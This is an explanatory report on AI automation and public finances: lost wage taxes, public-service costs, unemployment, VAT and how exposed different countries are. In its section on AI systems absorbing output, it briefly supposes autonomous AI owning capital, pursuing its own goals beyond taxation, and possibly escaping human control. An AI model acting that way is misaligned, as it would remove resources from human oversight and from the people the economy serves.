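| OBR, lower wage share (UK, to 2075-76) | None | Wages fall from 40% to 20% of GDP | Not included | Negative: tax falls by 3.8% of GDP |
| OBR, higher productivity (UK, to 2075-76) | 0.3 points more productivity growth a year | Unchanged | Either lags behind GDP or keeps its share | Positive: debt is lower by 120% of GDP, or only slightly lower |
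| ITIF (US, ten years) | None beyond past average growth | Falls from 57%, by as much as it takes to cut revenue | Not included | Positive: cash revenue rises unless the share falls to about 52% in one year |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenarios 1 to 3 (US, 30 years) | GDP 16% higher | Unchanged | Lags behind GDP | Positive: debt is lower by 39% to 49% of GDP |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 4 (US, 30 years) | GDP 35% higher | Falls sharply | Lags behind GDP | Positive: debt is lower by 49% of GDP |
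| Yale, July 2026 (US, 2030) | Growth of 3.3% a year | Falls | Not included | Positive: revenue is 3.3% higher |
| Yale, May 2026 (US, 30 years) | Productivity growth of 2.5% a year | Not the main concern | Steady, or higher to support displaced workers | Positive: debt levels off, or rises more slowly |
| Harris and colleagues (US, 2036) | A once-in-a-generation productivity boom | Falls in the scenarios specific to AI | Rises for pensions, benefits, interest and defence | Positive: the deficit shrinks, but by less than half as much as in an ordinary boom |
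| Casas and Torres (rich-country average, long run) | Little until automation reaches 30%, then large | Almost disappears | Always equal to revenue | Negative: tax falls from 42% to 11% of output |

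## How automation changes the cost of public services and benefits

A government that loses revenue when income moves from pay to profit can still balance its budget if its costs fall by as much. AI could raise or lower those costs. Software may do some of the work of hospitals, schools and tax offices more cheaply. But public employers also compete for staff with private firms that AI has made more productive, and people who lose their jobs claim benefits.

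### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why city budgets kept rising. Schools and hospitals depend on people's time, so their productivity grows slowly, but they have to raise wages to keep up with wages elsewhere. Economists call the resulting rise in costs Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a country has 80 factory workers and 20 teachers, each paid £40,000 a year. Each factory worker makes 1,000 chairs a year, and each teacher has 25 pupils. Better methods then double the number of chairs each worker makes, and factories competing for staff double their pay. Schools have to match that pay or lose their teachers.

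| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs per factory worker | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Pay of every worker | £40,000 | £80,000 |
| Labour cost of a chair | £40 | £40 |
| Labour cost of teaching one pupil | £1,600 | £3,200 |
| Teachers' pay as a share of all pay | 20% | 20% |

Teaching a pupil now costs as much as 80 chairs instead of 40, although the lessons are the same. The state can still afford it, because a 20 per cent tax on everyone's pay covers teachers' pay in both years. The budget comes under strain if parents want smaller classes, and so more teachers, as they get richer, or if pay grows more slowly than the economy. If the factory owners kept the whole gain, neither the cost of schools nor the revenue from a tax on pay would rise.

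### A model with two sectors

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* combines the cost disease with the shift from pay to profit, using EU data for 2023. Its model has a private sector and a public-service sector, which covers public administration, defence, education, health and social work and makes up 18.3 per cent of value added. Automation works through the model as follows:

1. Each sector's work consists of many tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, does about 54 per cent of private-sector tasks and 22 per cent of public-service tasks, and people do the rest.
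2. AI allows capital to take over more tasks, at an initial saving of 20 per cent on each.
3. Private firms' costs fall. They compete for a fixed number of workers and bid up wages until the saving has gone.
4. Public employers have to pay the higher wage. They rely more on people, so a lesson or an operation becomes more expensive compared with private goods.
5. Firms rent more capital from world markets at an unchanged price, and output grows. Most of the extra income goes to the owners of capital, so the labour share falls.
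6. Tax rates stay where they were, at 37.0 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income.

The model's budget gap, which excludes interest on debt, is spending minus revenue, with everything measured as a share of value added:

*gap* = public services − (labour rate × labour share) − (capital rate × capital share) − (consumption rate × private consumption) − other taxes, net of benefits

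The researchers hold the last term constant. The consumption rate is also 19.6 per cent, by coincidence. With these rates, the change in the gap, or fiscal pressure, reduces to two terms:

*change in gap* = 1.196 × change in public services' share − 0.174 × change in labour share

The 0.174 is the labour–capital tax gap. The first multiplier is more than 1 because the state pays for public services and also collects no consumption tax on them. When public services grow as a share of the economy, private consumption shrinks as a share and brings in less tax.

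### Why the same automation can help or hurt the budget

In the benchmark scenario, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, capital takes over another 5 per cent of private-sector tasks and 2.5 per cent of public-service tasks. Wages rise by 2.8 per cent, and the cost of providing a given public service rises by 1.5 per cent. Automation on this scale would take 25 to 50 years at the pace the labour share has fallen in past decades, though AI could be faster.

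The analysis compares two spending policies. In one, the government expands public services as much as households would want, given their higher incomes and the higher cost of the services. In the other, it provides the same quantity as before.

| | Services keep up with demand | Services frozen in real terms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in the quantity of public services | 11.3% | 0% |
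| Effect of service spending on the gap, points of value added | +0.09 | −2.45 |
| Effect of the lower labour share on the gap | +0.79 | +0.91 |
| Total change in the gap | +0.87 | −1.54 |

The revenue loss is similar in both cases. If services keep up with demand, the labour share falls by about 4.5 points, which gives a revenue loss of about 0.79 points (4.5 × 0.174). The government still collects more money than before, but labour income grows by only 2.8 per cent, while capital income, which is taxed at about half the rate, grows by 23 per cent.

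Whether the budget gains or loses depends on spending. If services grow with demand, they take roughly the same share of a larger economy, so no saving offsets the lost revenue. If the government freezes services, the same number of lessons and operations takes up about 16 per cent of value added instead of 18, which saves more than the state loses in tax. Private consumption meanwhile rises by 17 per cent.

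The cost disease contributes less than a tenth of a point to the 0.87, and the tax gap almost all the rest. The cost disease contributes so little partly because the researchers assume that demand for services grows only in proportion to income. They point to American evidence that people spend a rising share of their income on health as they get richer, which would widen the gap. The OBR assumes the opposite for the UK, with each 1 per cent rise in income adding only 0.8 per cent to demand for health care.

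In all nine scenarios, in which 1 to 10 per cent of private-sector tasks are automated, the gap widens by 0.16 to 1.85 percentage points if public services grow with demand and narrows if the government freezes them. The benchmark increase is 0.87 points, about two-thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070. In the benchmark, the government could expand services by 7.3 per cent without widening the gap, about two-thirds of the growth that households would want.

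### Which spending policy is likelier

British history favours the first policy. Public spending excluding debt interest has risen from around 10 per cent of GDP in 1900 to about 40 per cent today, according to the OBR. Health and social security grew from around 6 per cent in the 1950s to 19 per cent, while defence shrank from about 8 per cent after the Second World War to 2.4 per cent by the end of the century. The UK can't repeat that shift from defence to health and social security, because it has promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent by 2035.

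Education's share of GDP shows no clear upward trend, so the OBR includes the cost disease in its projections for health but not for schools.

Governments can also restrict a service for years. English councils' spending power has fallen in real terms since 2010, and fewer people over 65 now receive publicly funded long-term care, although that age group has grown. One reason is that the government has not raised the wealth limit for receiving help since 2010.

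Current UK plans also rely on spending restraint. The OBR expects spending by government departments to fall from 21.5 per cent of GDP in 2026-27 to 20.0 per cent in 2031-32. Under these plans, some day-to-day services would face real-terms cuts from 2028-29 unless the government found an extra £11 billion by 2031-32. However, the OBR has found that governments usually spend more than they first planned once they set detailed budgets.

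A complete freeze while the economy grows by 14 per cent would therefore be very unusual. Governments are more likely to let health care keep up with demand and restrict services with fewer users or weaker public support. Hospitals are so expensive that they would largely determine whether this keeps overall growth below the break-even 7.3 per cent.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is unemployment. In the model, everyone whose tasks are automated finds other work at the going wage, so the government never loses all of a worker's tax or pays extra benefits. The researchers therefore expect their estimate of fiscal pressure to be too low.

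The model also has only one type of worker, taxed at the average rate. If the lost pay had been taxed at 47 per cent, the rate on the £150,000 UK salary discussed earlier, the benchmark revenue loss would be about 1.2 points instead of 0.8. AI companies earn no monopoly profits in the model either. If they did, and the government taxed those profits more heavily than ordinary capital income, the gap would be smaller.

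The results also depend on whether firms can get more capital. If they can't, which may be closer to the situation in the first few years, the rental price of capital rises and displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. Wages then fall by 9 to 10 per cent and output grows by only 0.6 per cent. The gap still widens by 0.47 points when services follow demand, but narrows by 0.34 points when the government freezes them. If foreign investors own all the added capital, the gap widens even with a freeze.

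### Unemployment and retraining

In March 2026, the OBR estimated the cost of higher unemployment by comparing its central forecast with four other paths for unemployment. In the central forecast at the time, UK unemployment peaked at about 5.3 per cent in 2026 and fell to 4.1 per cent by 2030. The amounts in the table are annual averages relative to that forecast.

| Scenario | Unemployment | Receipts | Borrowing |
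|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | Falls to 4.1% two years early | £16bn higher | £16bn lower |
| Deeper downturn | Peaks at 6.8%, then falls to 4.1% | £21bn lower | £20bn higher |
| Technology replaces workers | Settles at 5.5%, with GDP unchanged | £6bn lower | £9bn higher |
| Labour costs rise | Settles at 5.5%, with lower GDP | £11bn lower | £15bn higher |

In the technology scenario, roughly 500,000 more people are out of work by 2030 than in the central forecast. The remaining workers become productive enough to make up for the lost jobs, but their pay doesn't rise and the gain goes to profits. Higher corporation tax replaces part of the lost income tax, national insurance and VAT. Government borrowing rises by £9 billion a year, including £3 billion for benefits. This increase is three-fifths of the £15 billion margin by which the government expects to meet its main budget rule.

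The deeper downturn costs more than twice as much because pay grows more slowly and stays lower even after unemployment returns to normal. If companies delay AI layoffs until a recession, as Goldman Sachs expects, the government could face both costs at once.

The OBR doesn't specify which workers lose their jobs in the technology scenario. For a well-paid professional, the lost tax far exceeds the cost of benefits. The state would lose £80,500 of tax on a £150,000 salary, while universal credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, pays a single person over 25 roughly £5,000 a year before help with rent. People with savings above £16,000 usually can't claim it. Countries that link unemployment benefit to previous earnings pay more. Germany pays 60 per cent of former take-home pay, or 67 per cent to parents, up to a ceiling and usually for no more than a year.

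The OBR warns that a lasting rise in unemployment may lead some people to stop looking for work altogether. They may then claim health-related benefits, which are already among the least predictable parts of the budget. The OBR estimates that if the number of claimants kept growing as fast as it has since the pandemic, spending would be around £25 billion higher than forecast by 2031-32.

Retraining costs money at first but can raise revenue later. A year at an English university costs just under £10,000 in fees. For 500,000 people, that would be about £5 billion, excluding living costs, which is more than half the annual borrowing in the technology scenario.

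Suppose a displaced programmer could either take a £30,000 job now or train for a year and then earn £50,000. The state would collect £8,600 a year in income tax and national insurance from the first job and £17,200 from the second. The year of training would cost the state £10,000 in fees, about £5,000 in living support and £8,600 in lost tax. The extra £8,600 a year would repay this in a little under three years. The state would never recover the money if the course didn't lead to the better job, which is a risk if the course prepares people for work that AI will soon be able to do.

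### Pensions and other benefits tied to earnings

Benefits that rise with earnings cost less relative to the economy when the labour share falls. Cash benefits, including pensions, cost EU governments 17.6 per cent of value added in 2023. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* normally assumes that these benefits grow as fast as the economy. In its benchmark scenario, that share would fall by about 1.5 percentage points if benefits rose with wages instead, and by about 2 points if they rose only with prices. Either fall would be larger than the 0.87-point rise in the gap.

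This saving resembles the one from freezing public services, because pensioners' incomes would fall behind the rest of the economy. It also assumes that the number of claimants stays the same, which it wouldn't if AI caused unemployment.

The UK's "triple lock" raised the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent, so the pension would have kept rising even if AI had held wages down. Any year in which inflation or 2.5 per cent exceeded earnings growth also raised the pension permanently relative to earnings. In July 2026 the OBR projected that state pension spending would rise from 5 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to around 9 per cent by 2075-76, or 7 per cent if the pension followed earnings alone. The government has since removed this ratchet, which the OBR expects to cut the long-term cost significantly. But the government also intends to expand publicly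 funded social care, at a cost that nobody can yet estimate.

By default, UK law raises most other benefits only with prices. If governments followed that rule until 2075-76, these benefits would lose more than half their value relative to earnings and would cost 3.1 per cent of GDP that year, compared with 6.4 per cent if they rose with earnings. But governments have often done more than the default, and spending on these benefits averaged 6.0 per cent of GDP over the four decades to 2018-19.

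### Savings from AI in public services

AI could directly reduce the cost of public services, but automating public jobs doesn't always help the budget. In every row of the next table, 5 per cent of private-sector tasks shift to capital, and only the amount of automation in public services changes.

| Public-service tasks that capital takes over | Change in gap if services keep up with demand | Change in gap if services are frozen |
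|---|---|---|
| None | +0.83 points | −1.29 points |
| 2.5% | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| 5% | +0.92 points | −1.78 points |

If services are frozen, faster automation in hospitals and offices saves money. If services follow demand, it slightly widens the gap. Wages in the model depend only on private-sector automation, so all the extra income goes to capital, which is taxed at a lower rate, while the larger economy increases demand for services.

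AI that helps public employees work faster has a better effect because it narrows the gap under both spending policies. If it helps a teacher prepare lessons or a doctor reach a diagnosis, each lesson or diagnosis costs less and no income moves from labour to capital.

Saving staff time reduces spending only if the employer hires fewer people. A nurse who spends half an hour less on notes can see more patients, which improves the service but leaves the wage bill unchanged. The Civil Service study discussed earlier projected savings of £5.2 billion from redesigning jobs, which is only about 0.16 per cent of GDP.

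The state also saves less than a private firm when it replaces someone who then can't find work. An official on £50,000 costs £56,750 including employer national insurance, but £17,200 of that comes back to the state in tax. The net saving is about £39,500, before paying for the AI and any benefits the official claims.

Health care offers by far the largest possible saving. The OBR projects that UK health spending will rise from 8 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 13 per cent in 2075-76, partly because it expects costs to grow by about 1 per cent a year for reasons other than ageing and rising incomes. In 2024 it attributed around three-quarters of that 1 per cent to the cost disease. Without this extra 1 per cent a year, health spending would reach only about 9 per cent of GDP. The difference of roughly 4 per cent of GDP is slightly more than the revenue the UK would lose if the wage share halved.

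To save that much, AI would have to help hospitals keep pace with the rest of the economy for 45 years, and new treatments often add to costs. But between late 2024 and mid-2026, output per worker grew by only 1.5 per cent a year in health and social work and fell by 1.7 per cent a year in education, according to the OBR. It grew by 3.7 per cent a year in professional, scientific and technical services and by 7.6 per cent in information and communication. The OBR cautions that such figures can be very volatile over short periods. If the professional and health rates lasted ten years, output per worker would rise by 44 per cent in professional firms and by 16 per cent in health care, and hospitals would have to compete with those firms for staff.

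## Whether consumption taxes would hold up

The last premise of the fragility argument is that taxes on consumption won't fill the gap left by lost taxes on pay. A firm owes the same VAT on its sales whether people or software do the work, but households pay VAT out of their incomes. If displaced professionals spend less, and the people who gain from AI save the money or spend it abroad, VAT receipts fall too.

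### VAT when professionals lose pay

Households pay about 70 per cent of UK VAT, according to the OBR's guide to VAT, and this part moves almost one-for-one with their spending. About half of household spending is taxed at the standard rate of 20 per cent, while many foods, children's clothes and books carry no VAT. A 20 per cent tax is a sixth of the VAT-inclusive price, so roughly 8 per cent of a typical household's spending goes on VAT.

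The professional on £150,000 takes home about £91,300. If they spend £75,000 of that, the state collects about £6,000 in VAT, compared with £80,500 in income tax and national insurance. If they lose the job, find another at £75,000 and spend all of their £54,100 take-home pay, VAT falls by £1,700, or 28 per cent, while income tax and national insurance fall by 61 per cent.

Spending from savings limits the fall in VAT for a while. If the same person draws £10,000 a year from savings, VAT falls by only £900. The OBR (2026) estimates that the average person's VAT bill peaks in their mid-50s and stays high just after state pension age, probably because people spend lump sums from their pensions. It then drops steeply. A lawyer who loses work at 55 might use up a pension pot in the same way, so the Treasury would lose the income tax at once and much of the VAT years later.

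The owners of capital spend less of each extra pound than workers do, because they tend to be richer. In one OBR scenario, the wage share halves and profits rise to match. If workers then spent 95 per cent of their take-home pay and owners spent 40 per cent of their after-tax profit in the UK, VAT revenue would fall by about 0.4 per cent of GDP. If owners spent nothing in the UK, it would fall by about 0.8 per cent. These spending rates are illustrative, but even the larger loss is much smaller than the 3.8 per cent of GDP that the OBR expects the state to lose in taxes on wages and profits.

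Income that leaves the country can do more damage to consumption tax revenue. In the benchmark scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, EU residents own all the capital and spend all their income. The paper also tests a case in which foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, so that residents own about 80 per cent of the total. The foreign investors spend their income in their own countries, so European governments collect no consumption tax on it.

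| Who owns the added capital, and who taxes its income | Change in budget gap if services follow demand | Change in budget gap if services are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, taxed at home | +0.9 points | −1.5 points |
| Foreigners, taxed where the capital is used | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |
| Foreigners, taxed only in their own country | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |

The frozen-services column isolates the effect on consumption tax. The gap changes by about 1.7 points of value added between the first row and the second, all of it from lost consumption tax on income that went abroad. When services follow demand, the loss is barely visible, because residents who haven't become richer don't ask for more public services. The benchmark understates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that residents save nothing.

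Lower prices can also reduce VAT. Suppose a household used to pay a solicitor £1,200, including £200 of VAT, and now gets the same advice free from a chatbot. If it spends the £1,200 on its usual mix of goods instead, the state collects about £100 in VAT. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, lists free services and profits booked abroad among the ways that AI's gains escape tax. The researchers, who work with the Windfall Trust, a policy group concerned with AI's economic effects, simulated six scenarios for an average rich country. Total tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly flat to 15 per cent lower. After paying for support for displaced workers, governments were up to 28 per cent worse off. The researchers do not offer these figures as predictions.

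VAT revenue could also rise. Arun Advani, a tax economist at Warwick University quoted in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, points out that if AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, both wages and consumption could grow.

### A tax on wages, rents and existing wealth

Economists regard a consumption tax as roughly equivalent to a tax on the income and wealth that people spend. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove a version of this. A constant tax on all consumption at rate *c* has the same effect as a tax on wages and on existing wealth at the rate

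*c* / (1 + *c*)

A 20 per cent consumption tax reduces what a worker can buy by as much as a 16.7 per cent wage tax. Someone who earns £120 and pays the consumption tax can buy goods priced at £100 before tax. With the wage tax instead, they take home £100 and buy the same goods.

Saving doesn't change the result. If the person invests the £120 for a year at 5 per cent, they have £126, which buys goods worth £105 after the consumption tax. Under the wage tax they invest £100 and end up with the same £105. A consumption tax therefore leaves the ordinary return on new saving untaxed. It does tax economic rent once the owners spend it.

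People who already have savings when the tax begins or its rate rises bear an extra cost. After a new 20% tax, £120 in the bank buys only £100 of goods. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax is a hidden levy on existing wealth. UK household wealth has grown from around three times GDP in about 1980 to around seven times, according to the OBR. But much of it is housing, and homeowners pay no VAT on the benefit of living in their own homes.

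A consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages, rents and existing wealth. If wages shrink, the part that falls on wages would shrink too, leaving the parts on rents and existing wealth. Because most households pay for what they buy out of their wages, a consumption tax only partly meets the call by Wenger and his RAND colleagues for revenue that doesn't depend on wages.

The equivalence also holds over a lifetime of spending, not in each year's budget, because a wage tax raises money when people earn and a consumption tax raises it when they spend. If an investor makes £1 million from AI shares and leaves it to their children, the state may not collect VAT on the money for decades, and it never will if the family moves abroad before spending it.

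### How far VAT would have to rise

If people kept buying the same goods, each extra point on the UK's standard VAT rate would raise about £9 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Replacing the 3.8 per cent of GDP lost in the OBR's scenario would take about 13 points, for a rate of 33 per cent. The rate would have to be higher still because people would buy less at the higher prices. The highest standard rate in the EU is Hungary's, at 27 per cent.

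The government could tax more of what households buy instead. Charging 20 per cent on the half of household spending that now bears little or no VAT would raise about £120 billion on paper, enough to fill the same gap. That half includes food and rent, which take up more of a poor household's budget than a rich one's.

The main objection to replacing taxes on professional salaries with VAT is that VAT takes a larger share of take-home pay from lower earners. A 13-point rise would cost a worker on £30,000 who spends all their take-home pay about £1,400 a year, or 5.4 per cent of that pay. It would cost a professional on £150,000, who saves some of theirs, about 4.4 per cent. By contrast, income tax takes about 12 per cent of the worker's salary and 36 per cent of the professional's.

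Defenders of VAT reply that people eventually spend most of what they earn, so measuring the tax against a single year's income exaggerates the burden on pensioners, students and others whose income is temporarily low. Measured against spending, the UK's VAT is close to proportional, largely because it isn't charged on food. Korinek and Lockwood add that a flat tax becomes progressive if the government shares out the proceeds equally. Suppose one household spends £20,000 a year and another spends £100,000. A new 5 per cent tax on everything would raise £1,000 from the first and £5,000 from the second. If each then received £3,000, the poorer household would gain £2,000 and the richer one would lose £2,000.

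But a government that hands back all £6,000 has nothing left for its budget gap. If it compensates only the poorer household, it keeps £5,000. The UK already partly compensates poorer households automatically, because a VAT rise pushes up prices and most benefits rise with them. Low-paid workers who claim no benefits would get nothing unless the government also cut their other taxes.

Raising VAT during layoffs would also be badly timed, because it would further reduce spending that is already falling. A layoff cuts the worker's income and that of other businesses, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) centres its model on this second loss. Governments usually cut VAT when spending falls. The UK cut its standard rate to 15 per cent for 13 months from December 2008, and cut VAT on hospitality from 20 to 5 per cent in July 2020. Japan raised its consumption tax from 5 to 8 per cent in April 2014,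 and household spending fell so sharply that the government twice postponed the next rise, from 2015 to 2019.

A government could avoid some of this damage by legislating a gradual rise years ahead. People would then have a reason to buy sooner, which would support demand while jobs are being lost. But wealthy households would also have time to spend or move their savings before the higher rate applied, so the hidden levy on wealth would raise less.

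### While people still consume most of the output

Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme future than any of the UK scenarios, one in which machines can do almost all economically valuable work. They divide the change into two stages according to who uses the economy's output.

| | Taxes on pay | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
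| AI does most of the work, people consume most of the output | Negligible | Main role | Supporting role |
| AI systems absorb much of the output themselves | Negligible | Negligible | Main role |

Taxes on pay drop out because their maximum yield falls with the labour share. If labour receives a share *s* of output, and *e* measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise, the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

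*s* / (1 + *e* × *s*)

When *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output if labour receives 60 per cent, and 18 per cent if labour receives 20 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood prefer consumption taxes to taxes on the ordinary return on capital because taxing the return penalises people who wait to spend. Someone who invests £1,000 at 5 per cent for 30 years has about £4,320. If the state takes a fifth of each year's return, they have about £3,240, a quarter less, while someone who spends the £1,000 at once loses nothing. A consumption tax at a constant rate reduces what both can buy by the same proportion. In their model, a government can make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing any tax on the ordinary return with a consumption tax.

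They find that in an economy with no paid work, the government can bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it likes by raising the consumption tax without limit and sharing out the proceeds, since it no longer has to worry about discouraging work. They don't recommend this. In practice, evasion, administrative costs and people doing more for themselves at home would limit the rate. Once the rate reaches that limit, a tax on the ordinary return on capital becomes a worthwhile supplement.

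They estimate that if the United States raised all its tax, about a quarter of GDP, from consumption in today's economy, it would need a rate of about 37.5 per cent on everything people buy. The same calculation for the UK, where taxes are 36 per cent of GDP and household spending is about 60 per cent, gives a rate of about 60 per cent. The rate would have to be higher if people consumed a smaller share of output.

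In his published discussion of Korinek and Lockwood's paper, Weinzierl (2025) agrees that governments will probably use consumption taxes more, even if the labour share stays well above zero. He doesn't expect much upheaval, because most rich countries already have a VAT and US tax breaks for saving make the income tax work like a consumption tax for most households. He also expects that fairly low rates could fund the state in a time of abundance. That depends on public spending growing more slowly than the economy, which British history gives little reason to expect.

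Weinzierl is more worried about displaced workers. Korinek and Lockwood's model supports them with an equal payment to everyone, in effect a universal basic income. Weinzierl doubts that this would help societies adjust, and suggests topping up earnings through large negative tax rates to encourage work that has personal meaning or draws on human talents. Korinek and Lockwood say that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account when deciding whether to work, such as social ties or political stability. The disagreement is therefore about how much these benefits are worth, which the tax model can't determine.

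### Different rates for different goods

Most economists now advise taxing nearly all goods at the same rate, because a government can redistribute more efficiently through the income tax than by taxing yachts more heavily than bread. Korinek and Lockwood argue that this advice depends on the importance of paid work. Today the main harm from high taxes is that people work less, which keeps rates low enough that other distortions matter little. If work no longer limited rates, they could rise much further. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 40 per cent tax does about four times the damage of a 20 per cent one.

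High uniform rates push people towards things the state can't tax, including their own time. A consumption tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but leaves washing up by hand untaxed, so some people will wash up by hand when they would rather not. The government can partly correct this by charging higher rates on goods used in time-consuming activities and on goods used alongside untaxed or easily hidden purchases. Economists call this Ramsey taxation, after Frank Ramsey, who developed the theory in the 1920s.

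Weinzierl isn't convinced that fine-tuned rates would be worth the trouble, though he admits it is hard to be sure. The case for them is weak at the UK's present rates. The food exemption already costs a lot of revenue, and every new boundary between rates gives firms a reason to relabel their products.

### When AI systems absorb the output

Consumption taxes fail if people stop consuming most of what the economy makes. Korinek and Lockwood describe an economy in which a few owners already have all they want, and AI companies or autonomous AI systems reinvest nearly everything in more machines. Human consumption then becomes too small a tax base, and the state has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. They would reserve taxes on computing hardware and robots mainly for this stage.

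They treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut each year from a growing forest. The model works as follows:

1. An AI system owns all the capital. Each year it has that capital plus whatever the capital has produced.
2. It spends a fixed share on its own goals, which the state can't tax.
3. The state takes a fraction *τ* of the remainder, and people consume it.
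4. The AI system reinvests the rest, which becomes next year's capital.

A higher *τ* gives people more this year but leaves less capital to harvest in every later year. How much the later years count depends on the discount factor *β*, the value people put on consumption next year relative to this year. A *β* of 0.96 corresponds to a discount rate of about 4 per cent. Apart from terms that the tax doesn't affect, people's total welfare is

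ln *τ* / (1 − *β*) + *β* × ln(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *β*)²

The first term is the gain from a bigger harvest each year, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The total is highest when

*τ* = 1 − *β*

With *β* at 0.96, the best rate is 4 per cent. It would be 2 per cent in a more patient society with a *β* of 0.98, and 10 per cent in a less patient one with a *β* of 0.90.

The 4 per cent tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it is heavier than it sounds. Suppose the AI system starts the year with 100 units of capital and has 120 after production and its own spending. People receive 4 per cent of the 120, or 4.8 units, which is 24 per cent of the year's growth.

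The simple formula assumes preferences under which faster growth does not change the best tax rate. Korinek and Lockwood also consider the more realistic case in which people are less willing to wait for a richer future. With the same *β* and 20 per cent growth before tax, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent. People then receive about 13 units in the first year instead of 4.8, but capital grows by 7 per cent a year instead of 15. After about 14 years, they receive less each year than they would have under the lower tax. The choice of rate therefore depends on ethical judgements about present and future people as much as on economics.

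The model also leaves out avoidance, because its AI system spends the same share on its own goals whatever the tax rate and has no other country to move to. Existing corporation tax could provide the legal framework for a harvesting tax, because it already applies to entities that aren't people. But it lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return, and a harvesting tax would have to include that return.

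If people still control the AI at this stage, Weinzierl sees no great difficulty. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits, whatever the theory recommends, and he argues that they do so partly to make citizens see the economic system as legitimate. That reason would be stronger if a few owners had become enormously rich, and slower investment would matter less in an economy with plenty of everything. If people don't control the AI, he asks why it would let anyone tax it, and suspects that taxation would no longer mean much.

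## Which states have most to lose

The fragility argument applies more strongly to some countries than to others. A country with many lawyers and programmers whose work AI can do may still lose little revenue if it taxes profit almost as heavily as pay. Another may have fewer such jobs but be unable to borrow when revenue falls. Five features make a state fragile.

| Feature | Why it adds to the risk | A state that has it | A state that doesn't |
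|---|---|---|---|
| Much exposed professional work | AI can do more of the work that the state taxes | Luxembourg, 21% of task content | Turkey, 12% |
| Income tax concentrated on high earners | Each lost professional salary costs more revenue | UK, where a tenth of taxpayers pay 60% | Bulgaria, with a flat 10% rate |
| Wide labour–capital tax gap | The state collects much less when pay becomes profit | Slovakia, 29 points | Netherlands, 7 points |
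| Little domestic ownership of AI | The owners pay tax and spend their income abroad | Most of Europe | United States |
| Little room to borrow | The government has to cut spending or raise taxes at once | California | Luxembourg, with debt of about 26% of GDP |

### Why the rankings disagree

Coface's *Switzerland among the most AI-exposed countries* ranks Luxembourg as the most exposed of nearly 30 advanced economies. The UK follows with nearly 20 per cent of task content exposed, then the Netherlands with about 19, Switzerland with 18 and Ireland with 17. These countries host many company headquarters and therefore have many jobs in finance, IT and law. Italy's figure, reported by Di Michele in *Labour*, is lower at 15.5 per cent because more Italians work in shops, hotels, transport and factories.

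A study of EU jobs by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, nearly reverses this order. It separates occupations that may grow as AI lowers their costs (12 per cent of employment) from those that AI could soon automate (14 per cent). Luxembourg, Sweden and the Netherlands have more of the first group, while Germany, Greece and Italy have more of the second. OpenAI has an interest in stressing growth, but the distinction matters for revenue because an accountant whose clients buy more advice keeps paying tax.

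*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* compares how the same amount of automation would affect each EU country's budget. In the benchmark scenario, where public services grow in line with demand, the budget gap widens by 0.41 points of value added in Luxembourg and 0.42 in the Netherlands, the smallest increases in the EU. It widens by 1.38 points in Greece and 1.43 in Slovakia. Most of the difference comes from the gap between taxes on labour and capital.

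The next table shows exposure and the tax gap. The last column roughly scales each country's result by its exposure relative to Germany's. This is reasonable because the model's results grow almost in proportion to the amount of automation.

| Country | Exposed task content | Labour–capital tax gap | Rise in budget gap, same automation everywhere | Rise in budget gap, scaled by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
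| Luxembourg | 21% | 7.3 points | 0.41 points | 0.51 points |
| Netherlands | 19% | 7.1 points | 0.42 points | 0.47 points |
| Ireland | 17% | 22.4 points | 1.20 points | 1.20 points |
| Germany | 17% | 17.5 points | 0.86 points | 0.86 points |
| France | 16% | 11.6 points | 0.59 points | 0.56 points |
| Italy | 15.5% | 24.3 points | 1.20 points | 1.09 points |

Luxembourg and the Netherlands still lose least. Exposure varies by less than a factor of two, from 12 per cent in Turkey to 21 per cent in Luxembourg, while the tax gap varies by a factor of four. Even if Slovakia were no more exposed than Turkey, its budget gap would widen by about one point, twice as much as the Dutch gap.

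The model applies a single average tax rate to pay, so it understates the losses of countries with steeply rising income taxes. The Dutch average is 30 per cent. If AI replaced Dutch professionals who paid 45 per cent, the tax gap on their work would be 22 points instead of 7, and the revenue loss would be about 1 point of value added instead of 0.3. The extra loss would be much smaller in countries with a flat income tax, such as Hungary or Bulgaria, so the true differences between countries are probably smaller than the table shows.

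Greece's place near the top is the least certain. The model counts all the income of the self-employed as capital income, and in Greece that income is 22 per cent of GDP but yields tax of less than 1 per cent of GDP. Counting two-thirds of it as pay more than halves Greece's tax gap and moves the country from second to twenty-third.

### When foreigners own the AI

All these figures assume that a country's own residents own the capital that replaces workers. Arquié and colleagues warn that many countries face a "double risk", in which the wage tax base shrinks and part of the capital income leaves the country. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, the EU's budget gap widens by 2.9 points instead of 0.87 if foreigners own all the added capital and pay tax only in their own countries.

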